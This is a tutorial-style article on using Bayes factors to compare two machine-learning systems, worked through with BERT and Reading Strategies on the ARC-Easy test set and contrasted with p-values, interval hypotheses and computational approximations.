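# Bayes factors for comparing two machine-learning systems

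## The problem: deciding whether one system is better from a finite test

A Bayes factor measures how strongly a set of observations favours one hypothesis over another. Researchers comparing two machine-learning systems can use it to weigh the hypothesis that both perform a task equally well against the hypothesis that they differ. The observations usually come from a test set, a fixed collection of questions with known answers that should not have appeared in the systems' training data. A system's observed accuracy is the share of these questions it gets right.

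Someone choosing between two systems cares mostly about how they will do on future questions, and the test set matters as a sample of those. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions as random draws from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of questions. A system's true accuracy is the share of that population it would answer correctly. Nobody can observe this share, so we estimate it from the system's accuracy on the test set. The part of the estimate's error that comes from which questions happened to be drawn is called sampling error.

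An example from Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates the size of this error. One system gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, and another gets 52. If each question has an even chance of being one that the first system gets right, its score varies between sets of 100 questions with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. A lead of two questions is therefore unremarkable, even if both systems always give the same answer to the same question. Language models often give different answers when asked the same question again, which adds a second source of variation. True accuracy is then an average over repeated answers as well as over questions.

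### Two systems and 2,376 science questions

*Not All Claims are Created Equal* (Sadeqi Azer, Khashabi and colleagues, 2019) compares two question-answering systems on the ARC-Easy test set. The first system answered 1,721 of the 2,376 questions correctly (72.4%), and the second answered 1,637 (68.9%).

The first system is BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. The second is Reading Strategies, which Sun, Yu and colleagues describe in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension with General Reading Strategies* (2018). They gave the original GPT model further training with techniques borrowed from human readers, such as marking the words in a passage that also occur in the question. Both systems are long out of date, but they are a convenient example because the counts are public and Sadeqi Azer and colleagues make the same comparison using several statistical methods, so anyone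 can check the arithmetic.

True accuracy on ARC-Easy means accuracy on school science questions that at least one of two crude programs can answer. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, collected science questions written for pupils of about 8 to 13, mostly with four answer options. They ran two programs on them, one that searched web text for the answer and one that measured which words tend to occur together. Questions that both programs got wrong went into a "Challenge" set, and the rest, including one on what a barometer measures, became ARC-Easy. Treating the ARC-Easy questions as a random draw from a larger population is an idealisation. Most examination boards release only a few practice tests, so Clark and colleagues took what they could find after months of searching. Formulas for sampling error don't account for any difference between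 released and unreleased questions.

Under that idealisation, Miller gives the standard error of an observed accuracy p on n right-or-wrong questions as √(p(1 − p)/n). For BERT this is √(0.724 × 0.276 / 2,376) = 0.0092, or 0.92 percentage points, and for Reading Strategies it is 0.95 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of √(0.92² + 0.95²) = 1.32 points for their difference. The observed gap of 3.5 points is more than 2.5 times this standard error, whereas a gap of 2 points would be only about 1.5 times as large. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such comparisons, likewise says that a 2-point gap on a few thousand questions is frequently within the noise.

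### Finished systems and training methods

"BERT is better than Reading Strategies" can be a claim about two finished systems or about the methods used to make them. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, calls the first a comparison of predictors and the second a comparison of learning algorithms. The main source of chance in comparing predictors is which questions are in the test. Comparing learning algorithms also involves variation in training, since a new run may start from different random values, use the examples in a different order or use a different sample of training data.

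That variation can be large. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 copies of BERT that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training examples. On most tasks the original BERT scored somewhere inside the range of the copies, so its published score was one draw from a spread. (On one task it beat all 25, and on a reading-comprehension test it did worse than all of them, which may partly reflect small differences in the training set-up.)

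In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned one model three times on the same Greek data, changing only the random seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 questions. They put the sampling error for a test of that size at ±3.4 points, but changing the seed alone moved the score by as much as 7.7. Three runs are too few to estimate the spread precisely, and two of the scores are nearly the same. Still, a gap of 3.5 points between two methods, each trained once, could come from the seed. The seed also matters when models are trained from scratch. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the benchmark accuracy of models with 1.3 billion parameters varied greatly across eight seeds, although accuracy on one benchmark, HellaSwag, stayed fairly stable. Training each method many times would address the problem, but *Signal and Noise*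 (2025) describes this as too expensive for large language models.

The counts 1,721 and 1,637 come from one version of each system, so they are evidence about those versions and don't settle which training method is better. From here on, we treat the systems as fixed and assume that only the questions vary.

### The significance test and its p-value

The usual way to judge the gap starts from a null hypothesis, H0, that the two systems have the same true accuracy, either exactly (the simplest version) or within a stated margin. The alternative hypothesis, H1, is that they differ, and computing a Bayes factor also requires specifying how large the difference may be under H1. If H0 holds exactly, the best estimate of the shared accuracy is (1,721 + 1,637) / (2 × 2,376) = 70.7%, and the expected number of correct answers is about 1,679 for each system. BERT had 42 more and Reading Strategies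 42 fewer.

The p-value is the probability of a lead of at least 84 questions if H0 is true. At an accuracy of 70.7%, one system's number of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(2,376 × 0.707 × 0.293) = 22.2 questions, and the difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of 22.2 × √2 = 31.4. The lead is therefore 84 / 31.4 = 2.68 standard deviations, which is called the z-score. On a normal curve, the probability of a value at least that high is 0.0037, the p-value that Sadeqi Azer and colleagues report. This p-value is one-sided, so it counts only leads for BERT. Counting equally large leads in either direction doubles it to 0.0074. The normal curve is a safe approximation here because Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept it for tests with thousands of questions, though they object to it for small ones. One weakness of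 the calculation is that it treats the two counts as independent, although both systems answered the same questions.

The p-value means that if the two systems had the same true accuracy, and every other assumption behind the calculation held, BERT would lead by 84 questions or more in about one test in 270. Researchers who use the customary threshold of 0.05 would reject H0.

This calculation assumes that the systems are equal, so 0.37% cannot be the probability that they are. The American Statistical Association warned against this reading in *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), and added that a p-value does not measure the size of a difference. The p-value also depends on every other assumption behind the calculation. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) points out that a p-value can be small because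 H0 is false, but also because someone ran many comparisons and published the one with the smallest p-value.

People who use these tests often misread them. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues asked 55 researchers in natural language processing what it means for one classifier to beat another at a significance level of 0.01. The most popular answer, which is wrong, was that the same classifier would come out ahead in a repeat of the experiment with 99% probability.

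### Why a large p-value cannot show equality

Suppose Reading Strategies had answered 1,700 questions correctly instead of 1,637. BERT's lead would shrink to 21 questions, or 0.9 points, and the two-sided p-value would rise to 0.50. This would not show that the systems are equally good. The same test applied to the hypothesis that BERT's true accuracy is 1.8 points higher also gives a p-value of about 0.50, because the observed lead of 0.9 points is halfway between 0 and 1.8. The data fit a true lead of 1.8 points as well as they fit equality, and they fit a lead of 0.9 points better than either. Greenland and colleagues note that whenever the p-value for H0 is below 1, some other hypothesis is more compatible with the data.

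A large p-value may also mean only that the test was short. If the two systems answered 72 and 69 of 100 questions correctly, their accuracies would be close to those in the real example, but the one-sided p-value would be 0.32. Even with the full 2,376 questions, if BERT's true lead were one percentage point, the result would be "non-significant" (a one-sided p-value of 0.05 or more) about four times in five.

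*Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* (Dienes, 2014) shows how much p-values can vary between runs of the same experiment. Dienes repeatedly simulated an experiment with a real population effect and a 50% chance of detecting it. One run gave a p-value of 0.028 and the next gave 0.817. Only the random sample had changed, so the 0.817 was no evidence that the effect was absent.

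Ronald Fisher, who devised this kind of test, wrote that the null hypothesis is "never proved or established, but is possibly disproved" (quoted in *On universal common ancestry, sequence similarity, and phylogenetic structure*). A significance test can therefore reject H0 or leave the question undecided, but it can never accept H0. This is a problem for a developer who hopes to replace an expensive model with a cheaper one and needs evidence that the cheaper one performs as well. If the result is not significant, the data may support equality, or they may be too weak to support either hypothesis. The p-value can't distinguish these cases because it is calculated from H0 alone, without considering how well H1 would have predicted the same data.

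Dienes discusses two other remedies, power calculations and interval estimates, but objects that both generally require someone to state the smallest difference that matters, which can be the hardest thing to specify. He prefers the Bayes factor because it uses H1's predictions directly and can favour either hypothesis or neither. However, someone must then specify what H1 predicts.

### Likelihood, prior and posterior

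The likelihood of a value of the true accuracy is the probability of the observed data if that value were correct. BERT gave 1,721 correct answers out of 2,376. The probability of exactly that count would be 0.0164 if BERT's true accuracy were 72%, and 0.0006 if it were 70%. Both probabilities are small because any exact count is improbable, but their ratio is what matters, and it is about 27 to 1 in favour of 72%. Greenland and colleagues note that the word "likelihood" is misleading, because the likelihood of a value is a probability of the data, not the probability that the value is correct.

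Calculating that second probability requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over the unknown quantity, fixed before anyone sees the test results. For example, if someone believes that BERT's true accuracy is either 70% or 72% and finds both equally plausible, their prior gives each value a probability of 0.5.

The posterior is the same distribution after updating on the results. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying each prior probability by the corresponding likelihood and rescaling so that the total is 1. The posterior probability of the value 72% is (0.5 × 0.0164) / (0.5 × 0.0164 + 0.5 × 0.0006) ≈ 0.96.

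A realistic prior covers every possible accuracy. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues use a uniform prior, under which all accuracies from 0 to 100% are equally plausible. The posterior average is then (1,721 + 1) / (2,376 + 2) = 72.4%. They also mention a prior for readers who already expect an accuracy near 75%, which acts like 12 extra questions with 9 correct answers. The posterior average is then (1,721 + 9) / (2,376 + 12), which is again 72.4%. With this many questions, the prior hardly affects the estimate of a single accuracy. A Bayes factor is far more sensitive to the prior, because the prior on the difference between the two systems determines what H1 predicts.

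## What a Bayes factor measures and how to compute it

Bayes' rule works for whole hypotheses as well as for single values of an accuracy. If D stands for the test results, the probability of H1 after seeing them is

P(H1 | D) = P(D | H1) × P(H1) / P(D)

where the vertical bar means "given". The equation for H0 has the same P(D) in its denominator, so dividing one equation by the other removes it:

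P(H1 | D) / P(H0 | D) = [P(D | H1) / P(D | H0)] × [P(H1) / P(H0)]

The left-hand side is the posterior odds of H1 against H0, which equal the prior odds (the last bracket) times the Bayes factor BF10. BF10 is the ratio P(D | H1) / P(D | H0). Its inverse, BF01 = 1/BF10, measures the support for H0 over H1.

Suppose one researcher gives H1 prior odds of 10 to 1 and another gives it 1 to 10. They will end up with different posterior odds, but if they agree on what each hypothesis predicts, both will multiply their prior odds by the same number, the Bayes factor. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) therefore describes Bayes factors as the change in prior odds after observing the data.

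The marginal likelihoods P(D | H1) and P(D | H0) are the probabilities of the observed data under each hypothesis, averaged over any values that hypothesis leaves unspecified, such as the systems' exact accuracies. *Diagnosing the Misuse of the Bayes Factor in Applied Research* (Tendeiro, Kiers and colleagues, 2024) describes the Bayes factor as comparing how well the hypotheses predict the data. If BF10 is 5, the observed data were five times as probable under H1 as under H0.

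### A coin tossed five times

Nicenboim and Vasishth (2016), in *Statistical methods for linguistic research*, illustrate the calculation with a coin that lands heads four times in five tosses. H0 is that the coin is fair, so the probability of heads is 0.5. H1 is that the probability of heads is 0.8. There are five ways to get exactly four heads, so the two probabilities are

under H0: 5 × 0.5⁴ × 0.5 = 0.156

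under H1: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.410

BF10 is 0.410 / 0.156 = 2.6, which weakly favours H1. If the coin had landed heads twice, the probabilities would have been 0.313 under H0 and 0.051 under H1, and BF01 would have been 6.1, favouring H0. The same calculation can therefore support either hypothesis.

There was nothing to average here because each hypothesis named a single value. Usually H1 is vaguer. Nicenboim and Vasishth next consider a prior that gives the value 0.1 a probability of 0.4 and the value 0.8 a probability of 0.6. The marginal likelihood of four heads is then the average of the two likelihoods, weighted by the prior:

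0.4 × 0.00045 + 0.6 × 0.410 = 0.246

BF10 against the fair coin is now only 1.6. The value 0.1 received 40% of the prior but contributed almost nothing to BF10, because a coin with that bias would hardly ever give four heads in five flips.

A prior can also cover every value from 0 to 1. The weighted sum then becomes an integral,

P(D | H1) = ∫ P(D | θ) × prior(θ) dθ

where θ is the probability of heads. With a uniform prior the answer is simple. All six possible counts, from no heads to five, are equally probable before the coin is tossed, so four heads has a probability of 1/6, or 0.167. BF10 falls to 0.167 / 0.156 = 1.07, although H1 still includes the value 0.8, which fits the data best.

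The probabilities of all possible outcomes under a hypothesis add up to 1. A hypothesis that allows for many outcomes can't make any one of them very probable, so its marginal likelihood is lower than that of a narrower hypothesis under which the observed outcome was probable. Schad, Nicenboim and colleagues (2021), in *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors*, call this effect Occam's razor. The textbook chapter *Bayes factors* gives an example with 80 successes in 100 trials. The marginal likelihood is 0.0099 with a uniform prior on the success rate and 0.02 with a prior that leans moderately towards high rates. The Bayes factor is about 2 in favour of the second model, even though the two differ only in the prior.

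### The two question-answering systems

BERT answered k1 = 1,721 of the n = 2,376 questions correctly, and Reading Strategies answered k2 = 1,637 correctly. Under H0, both systems have the same true accuracy, with a uniform prior on that shared value. Under H1, each system has its own true accuracy, with a separate uniform prior on each. Like the significance test above, this calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent.

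We compute the marginal likelihood under H1 as we did for the coin. A uniform prior makes every count from 0 to 2,376 equally probable, so each system's count has a probability of 1/2,377. The probability of the observed pair is 1/2,377², or about 1 in 5.65 million.

Under H0 there is only one accuracy, θ, and the probability of the two counts given θ is

C(n, k1) × C(n, k2) × θ^(k1+k2) × (1 − θ)^(2n−k1−k2)

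where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k questions out of n. Averaging this over all values of θ from 0 to 1 gives

P(D | H0) = C(n, k1) C(n, k2) / [(2n + 1) C(2n, k1 + k2)]

which is about 1 in 6.7 million. Dividing this by the marginal likelihood under H1 gives the Bayes factor:

BF01 = (n + 1)² C(n, k1) C(n, k2) / [(2n + 1) C(2n, k1 + k2)] = 0.84

BF10 is therefore 1.19. (Anyone checking this should work with logarithms, since C(4,752, 3,358) has more than 1,200 digits.)

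The data were 1.19 times as probable under H1 as under H0, which is almost no evidence either way, but the two-sided p-value for the same counts was 0.0074, low enough to reject H0 at the usual threshold. Most of this discrepancy comes from averaging the likelihood over the prior. If the accuracies had been fixed in advance at the observed 72.4% and 68.9% under H1, and at the pooled 70.7% under H0, the Bayes factor would have been 36 in favour of H1. But nobody could have known those values in advance. With uniform priors, the average gap between the two systems under H1 is 33 percentage points, and there is an 81% probability that the gap exceeds 10 points. Most of the prior probability under H1 was therefore on gaps far larger than the observed 3.5 points. A prior concentrated on smaller gaps would give a different Bayes factor.

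### The Savage–Dickey ratio

There is a shortcut that gives the same answer without calculating either marginal likelihood. It uses only H1, and compares how plausible a difference of exactly zero was before and after the data:

BF01 = (posterior density at zero difference) / (prior density at zero difference)

Statisticians call this the Savage–Dickey density ratio. A density is the height of a probability curve, and it can be greater than 1.

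Under H1, the prior on the difference between the two accuracies is a triangle that runs from −1 (one system gets everything wrong and the other everything right) to +1, with a height of 1 at zero. The posterior is close to a normal curve with a mean of 0.035 and a standard deviation of 0.0132. Its height is about 30 at the peak and 0.84 at zero. The ratio of the posterior's height to the prior's at zero is 0.84 / 1 = 0.84, which agrees with the formula. Zero is well out in the tail of the posterior, but the posterior is so much narrower, and therefore taller, than the prior that the two heights at zero are similar.

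The shortcut follows from Bayes' rule. Within H1, the posterior density at zero equals the prior density at zero, times the probability of the data if the difference is zero, divided by P(D | H1). Moving the prior density to the other side gives

posterior density / prior density = P(D | zero difference, H1) / P(D | H1)

The right-hand side is BF01 only if its numerator equals P(D | H0). Both assume that the two systems have the same accuracy and average over its possible values, so they must use the same prior for it. More generally, H0's prior on the remaining unknowns must match the prior that H1 implies for them when the difference is zero (Mulder, Wagenmakers and Marsman, 2020, *A Generalization of the Savage-Dickey Density Ratio*). The condition holds here because, with two independent uniform priors, every value of the shared accuracy remains equally plausible when the difference is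 zero.

The condition is easy to break without noticing. Many statistical models measure the gap between two systems as a difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of an accuracy θ is ln(θ / (1 − θ)). Although two systems have equal log-odds exactly when they have equal accuracies, setting the difference in log-odds to zero implies a prior on the shared accuracy that peaks at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%, instead of a uniform prior. The Savage–Dickey ratio is then 1.05 instead of 0.84, and 1.05 is the correct BF01 only for an H0 with the peaked prior.

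*On resolving the Savage-Dickey paradox* (2009) discusses a related puzzle. The ratio seems to measure support for H0 using the posterior under H1, even though a difference of exactly zero has probability zero under H1. Conditioning H1 on a zero difference therefore has no single meaning until we choose how to measure the difference.

Mulder and colleagues describe a correction published by Verdinelli and Wasserman in 1995. It multiplies the Savage–Dickey ratio by the average of (the prior we want under H0) / (the prior that H1 implies), taken over the posterior for the shared accuracy when the difference is zero. In the log-odds version this average is 0.80, which brings BF01 from 1.05 back to 1.05 × 0.80 = 0.84. Mulder and colleagues also warn that the implied prior may make little sense. When they test whether a mean is zero, for example, the implied prior favours smaller variances under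 H0 than under H1, even though fixing the mean at zero can only leave more variation to explain.

### From the Bayes factor to a probability

To say how probable H1 is, we also need prior odds. The posterior probability of H1 is the posterior odds divided by one plus the posterior odds. With BF10 = 1.19, three different starting points give these results:

| Prior odds, H1 to H0 | Prior probability of H1 | Posterior odds, H1 to H0 | Posterior probability of H1 |
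|---|---|---|---|
| 1:4 | 20% | 0.30 | 22.9% |
| 1:1 | 50% | 1.19 | 54.3% |
| 4:1 | 80% | 4.75 | 82.6% |

The Bayes factor in the table gives nobody much reason to change their mind. A larger factor would shift their beliefs further. Tendeiro and colleagues calculate that with BF10 = 5, someone who starts at 80% ends at 95.2%.

The word "prior" has two meanings here. Prior odds describe how probable the hypotheses are relative to each other before seeing the data, whereas the prior on the accuracies describes which values to expect if a given hypothesis is true. Changing the prior odds from 1:4 to 4:1 changes the posterior probability but leaves the Bayes factor at 1.19, while changing the prior on the accuracies changes the Bayes factor. Reporting only a Bayes factor therefore avoids the choice of prior odds but still requires a prior on the accuracies.

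### Common misreadings

Bayes factors are unfamiliar to many people who evaluate language systems. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues checked 439 papers from a 2018 conference and found no Bayesian methods in them. Most of the researchers they surveyed had heard of Bayesian hypothesis testing but did not know the definition of a Bayes factor.

Psychologists use Bayes factors more often, but they also misread them. Tendeiro and colleagues found signs of misconceptions in a sample of 167 psychology articles. In an earlier study, *On the potential mismatch between the function of the Bayes factor and researchers' expectations* (2022), Wong and colleagues surveyed 108 researchers. Wong and colleagues worried most about people reading the Bayes factor as posterior odds and forgetting that it is a relative measure.

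In our example, reading the factor as posterior odds would mean saying that H1 is 1.19 times as probable as H0, which is true only for someone whose prior odds were 1:1. Even specialists can confuse Bayes factors with posterior odds. Tendeiro and colleagues describe a person who starts with odds of 4:1 for H1 and then obtains a BF10 of 0.27. The posterior odds are about 1.1, but they write that the *data* are 1.1 times more likely under H1. The data are actually 3.7 times more likely under H0, and H1 remains slightly more probable only because the person's prior odds favored it so strongly.

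The Bayes factor is also not the probability that BERT is the better system. H1 is only the hypothesis that the two true accuracies differ, so it includes the possibility that Reading Strategies is better. If H1 is true, the posterior probability that BERT is better is 99.6%. With prior odds of 1:1, the posterior probability of H1 is 0.543, so the probability that BERT is better is 0.543 × 0.996, or about 54%. Nearly all the remaining probability is that the two accuracies are exactly equal. The 99.6% and 54% figures come from the same data, and they differ because only the second accounts for the possibility that the systems are equal.

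A large Bayes factor can come from a small gap in accuracy. On a test 100 times as long, with accuracies near 71% and the same uniform priors, a gap of one percentage point would give a BF10 of about nine billion. The data would leave almost no doubt that the systems differ, but a buyer might reasonably ignore a one-point difference.

Because the Bayes factor is only a ratio, it can also strongly favour a bad hypothesis over a worse one. Suppose a coin lands heads five times in five tosses, and the only hypotheses are that the probability of heads is 0.1 or 0.2. The Bayes factor is 32 in favour of 0.2, but the result is almost 100 times more probable under 0.5, which was not included in the comparison. Schad and colleagues point out that posterior probabilities for hypotheses depend on assuming that one of the hypotheses compared is true. For BERT and Reading Strategies, both H0 and H1 treat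 the two sets of answers as independent. If that is wrong, both marginal likelihoods are wrong, and the error cannot be detected from the figure of 1.19.

### Estimating a Bayes factor when there is no formula

The marginal likelihood has an exact formula for two counts with two uniform priors, but not for most realistic models. If an evaluation covers several subjects, for example, the model might include a difficulty for each subject and a gap between the systems that varies by subject. The marginal likelihood is then an integral over dozens of unknowns and has to be approximated.

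Drawing many sets of values from the prior and averaging their likelihoods is simple but inefficient, because most draws contribute very little to the average. With uniform priors on the accuracies of BERT and Reading Strategies, only about 14 in 10,000 random pairs would fall within two standard errors of both observed scores. The inefficiency gets worse with each additional unknown.

Most software therefore draws values from the posterior with a family of algorithms called Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). Computing the Savage–Dickey ratio then requires only the height of the posterior at zero. *Bayesian Inference for Discrete Markov Random Fields Through Coordinate Rescaling* (2026) describes getting this height from a smooth curve fitted to the draws. The method's weakness is that few draws may fall near zero. For BERT and Reading Strategies, about 15 of 4,000 independent draws would fall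 at or below zero, so the estimated height would depend heavily on a few points. Schad and colleagues warn that the method can be unstable when the posterior is far from zero, which is also when the evidence against H0 is strongest.

Replacing the posterior with a normal curve avoids the problem of sparse draws. *A general approximation to nested Bayes factors with informed priors* (2022) develops this idea and shows that a normal prior on the difference then gives a simple formula. In our example, a normal curve with the posterior's mean and standard deviation gives a BF01 of 0.839, compared with an exact value of 0.841. With a few dozen questions, or accuracies close to 100%, the posterior can be visibly skewed and the approximation is less reliable.

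Bridge sampling is the usual choice for larger models. It estimates each marginal likelihood by comparing draws from the posterior with draws from a simpler distribution whose total probability is known. Schad and colleagues consider it much more powerful than the Savage–Dickey method, partly because it also works when H0 is not a special case of H1. But it needs many more draws than estimating an accuracy does, and with too few, the Bayes factor changes each time the analysis is run. To check for this, they recommend running the analysis at least twice on the same data.

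Repeated runs can agree and still be wrong, so Schad and colleagues also recommend a check called simulation-based calibration. The analyst picks H0 or H1 at random according to the prior odds, draws accuracies from that hypothesis's prior, simulates test results and computes the posterior probability of H1 from them. After, say, 500 repetitions, the average posterior probability of H1 should match its prior probability, apart from random variation. A clear mismatch means the computation is faulty. A match is reassuring but does not guarantee that the answer is right for any particular data set.

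### When rewriting a model changes its score

Some methods replace the marginal likelihood with a lower bound, which is easier to calculate and can't exceed the true value. In Large Language Bayes, for example, a language model writes many candidate statistical models as short programs, and each program is weighted by a bound on its marginal likelihood. Xu (2026), in *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*, shows that replacing the marginal likelihood with a bound can reverse a Bayes factor.

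Xu took a standard data set on eight schools and wrote the same statistical model in two ways. One program draws each school's effect directly from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and spread. The other draws a standard normal value, multiplies it by the spread and adds the mean. The two programs therefore have the same marginal likelihood, which Xu confirmed to within rounding error. But a common form of the bound gave one program 6.1 times the weight of the other, and refining the bound with 2,000 samples only reduced the ratio to 2.2.

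Errors of this size matter when the competing models are close. Xu compared the less favoured program with nine simpler models, and eight ranked above it under the refined bound, although their true marginal likelihoods were lower. Those reversals came from a cruder approximation than Large Language Bayes uses. With the published procedure, the two programs still differed by a factor of up to 1.9, and by up to 8.9 in a larger problem with 64 groups. Errors like these could easily push a BF10 of 1.19 below 1, but the Bayes factor for comparing two accuracies has an exact formula.

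No single way of writing the program is always safe, because which version gives the looser bound depends on the model and the data. Different writers also favour different forms. When Xu asked six language models to write such programs, one used the first form in all 47 of its programs that fitted either pattern, and another used the second form in all 57 of its own. Xu proposes generating alternative versions of each program automatically, checking that they are equivalent and keeping the highest bound. On the eight-schools data, this restored the correct ranking against all eight competitors.

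## Exactly equal, nearly equal, or better: the hypotheses compared

The Bayes factor of 1.19 for BERT and Reading Strategies compares exact equality with a difference of any size in either direction. Someone choosing between the two systems may have another question, such as whether the gap is too small to matter, or which system is better. Each question compares a different pair of hypotheses and so has its own Bayes factor. Calculating any of them requires stating both hypotheses, including the prior on the gap under each.

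*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) draws similar distinctions using a school district that tries out a reading app. Evidence that the app has exactly no effect and evidence that its effect is negligible support different claims. Calling an effect negligible requires a threshold, and the district sets one at 0.2 standard deviations before the study because a smaller gain would not justify the cost.

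### Four questions about the same test results

A point hypothesis sets the gap between two systems to a single value, usually zero. An interval hypothesis restricts it to a range around zero, such as less than one percentage point either way. A directional hypothesis puts it on one side of zero, or beyond some margin on that side. When two hypotheses are ranges under the same prior, the probabilities of those ranges under the prior and the posterior give the prior and posterior odds. The Bayes factor is the posterior odds divided by the prior odds.

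This is also easy to compute for models that have no exact formula. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) points out that draws from the posterior, which standard software produces, are enough. The analyst counts how many fall in each range.

With uniform priors on the two accuracies, the probability that BERT's lead is within one point of zero is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% before the test and 2.72% after it. The probabilities for the other range hypotheses are calculated the same way. Each pair of percentages in the table is in the same order as the hypotheses in the first column.

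| Hypotheses compared | Prior probabilities | Posterior probabilities | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap exactly zero; any other gap | see below | see below | 1.19 for a difference |
| Gap under 1 point; larger gap | 1.99%; 98.01% | 2.72%; 97.28% | 1.38 for the small gap |
| BERT better by over 1 point; everything else | 49.0%; 51.0% | 97.2%; 2.8% | 37 for BERT |
| BERT better; Reading Strategies better | 50%; 50% | 99.6%; 0.4% | about 270 for BERT |

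Exact equality has a prior probability of zero here, so its Bayes factor is the one calculated earlier from the marginal likelihoods.

The Bayes factor favours a gap under one point, even though the posterior probability of such a gap is only 2.72%. Its prior probability was even lower, so the data made it slightly more credible. Someone who had started with even odds between a gap under one point and a larger one would now give the smaller gap a probability of 58%.

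### Why the direction is clear and equality is not

Under uniform priors, "BERT is better" and "Reading Strategies is better" are symmetric hypotheses. Both put most of their prior on very large gaps, and the resulting penalty is the same for each, so it cancels in the ratio. The ratio favors BERT because the data fit a lead for BERT much better than a lead for Reading Strategies. When either hypothesis is compared with exact equality, the penalty applies to only one side and doesn't cancel.

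The data favor "BERT is better" over exact equality by a factor of only 2.4, but they favor exact equality over "Reading Strategies is better" by a factor of 113. Multiplying the two gives a factor of about 270 in favor of "BERT is better" over "Reading Strategies is better". This strong result for direction comes mostly from ruling out a lead for Reading Strategies rather than a tie.

The factor of 37 arises for the same reason. It compares "BERT is better by over one point" with everything else, which consists mostly of cases where Reading Strategies leads by more than a point, and the data almost rule those out. If we compare the same hypothesis about BERT with a gap under one point instead, the factor falls to 1.45.

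The one-sided p-value from the significance test and the posterior probability that Reading Strategies is better are both 0.0037. *Three insights from a Bayesian interpretation of the one-sided P value* (Marsman and Wagenmakers, 2017) explains that in many models the one-sided p-value approximates the posterior probability that the effect is below zero. It concludes that the p-value can serve as a Bayesian test of direction, but only when the null hypothesis is known from the outset to be false. *Redefine Statistical Significance Part VI*, a post on the Bayesian Spectacles blog, calls the direction of an effect a relatively easy question and its existence a much harder one. A researcher who reads 0.0037 as strong evidence against equality is mistaking evidence about which system is better for evidence that the systems differ at all.

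Directional hypotheses can also include a margin in the weaker system's favour. *baymedr* (2019), a paper on software for Bayes factors, covers tests of superiority, equivalence and non-inferiority, where non-inferiority means that one option is at most slightly worse than another. A developer who would accept Reading Strategies if it were less than five points worse than BERT could test that hypothesis. Its prior probability is 54.9% and its posterior probability is 86.7%, so the Bayes factor is 5.4 in its favour. For this developer, that is moderate support for choosing Reading Strategies, even though the same data favour BERT by 270 to 1 on direction.

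### How the margin changes the answer

The data do not determine whether one point is the right margin for "nearly equal", so the table shows BF01 for several margins. BF01 measures how strongly the data support a gap within the margin over a larger one.

| Margin, in points | Prior probability of a gap within it | Posterior probability | BF01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact equality) | – | – | 0.84 |
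| 0.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.97 |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.7% | 1.38 |
| 2 | 4.0% | 12.3% | 3.4 |
| 3 | 5.9% | 34.3% | 8.3 |

As the margin shrinks, the interval Bayes factor approaches the Bayes factor for exact equality. *Bayes Factor Testing of Linear and Nonlinear Effects in Additive Gaussian Process* (2026) proves this for its own models, then uses the result in computation by replacing an awkward exact zero with a narrow range.

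With a three-point margin, BF01 is 8.3 in favour of a gap below three points, even though the observed gap was 3.5. The alternative, a gap of at least three points, has the same handicap as before. Anyone who chose the margin after seeing these results could report a factor slightly below 1 or one above 8. The margin therefore has to be based on the application and set before the test.

### A published example

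Sadeqi Azer and colleagues work through the one-point comparison for these two systems. Their null hypothesis is that the true accuracies differ by less than one point, and they print

BF01 = (0.027 / 0.980) / (0.019 / 0.972) = 1.382

The first bracket should contain the posterior probabilities of the two hypotheses and the second their prior probabilities, so each pair should add up to 1. The printed pairs add up to 1.007 and 0.991. Apparently 0.980 and 0.972 were swapped in print. Swapping them back makes both sums 0.999, and all four numbers then match the probabilities calculated above, apart from rounding (the prior probability of 0.0199 appears as 0.019).

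The swap does not affect the conclusion. Recomputing the factor from unrounded probabilities gives 1.38, which agrees with the printed result, although the printed fractions give 1.41. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues are right that a value so close to 1 should hardly change anyone's mind about whether the gap is under one point.

The paper's introduction, however, attaches a similar number to a different claim. It says that the odds increase by a factor of 1.32 in favour of BERT's true accuracy exceeding that of Reading Strategies by a margin of one point. The Bayes factor for that claim against all alternatives is about 37. The worked example, which the paper presents as an assessment of this claim, tests the size of the gap regardless of direction, and its factor of 1.38 favours the small gap. A reader who saw only the introduction would conclude that 2,376 questions provide almost no evidence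 about whether BERT leads by more than a point. This example supports the paper's main advice to decide on the hypothesis before choosing a statistical method. Writing both hypotheses next to the number would have made the mismatch easy to spot.

### Is exact equality ever true?

Some statisticians object to testing exact equality at all. Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2017) write in *Time for a Change* that "there are no two classifiers whose accuracies are perfectly equivalent" (a classifier assigns inputs to categories). Two different systems answer some questions differently, and their true accuracies are equal only if the share of questions that only the first gets right exactly matches the share that only the second gets right. Nothing forces these shares to match, so they will differ in some decimal place. On this view, exact equality is false before anyone runs a test, and rejecting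 it shows only that the test had enough questions to detect the difference.

Benavoli and colleagues illustrate the last step with two simple classifiers, naive Bayes and a refinement of it called AODE, on a hepatitis data set. They measured the difference in accuracy 100 times by repeatedly splitting the data into training and test sets. The p-value was 0.077 with 15 of the measurements but fell to 0.048 with all 100, below the usual 0.05 threshold, although the estimated difference was well under one percentage point.

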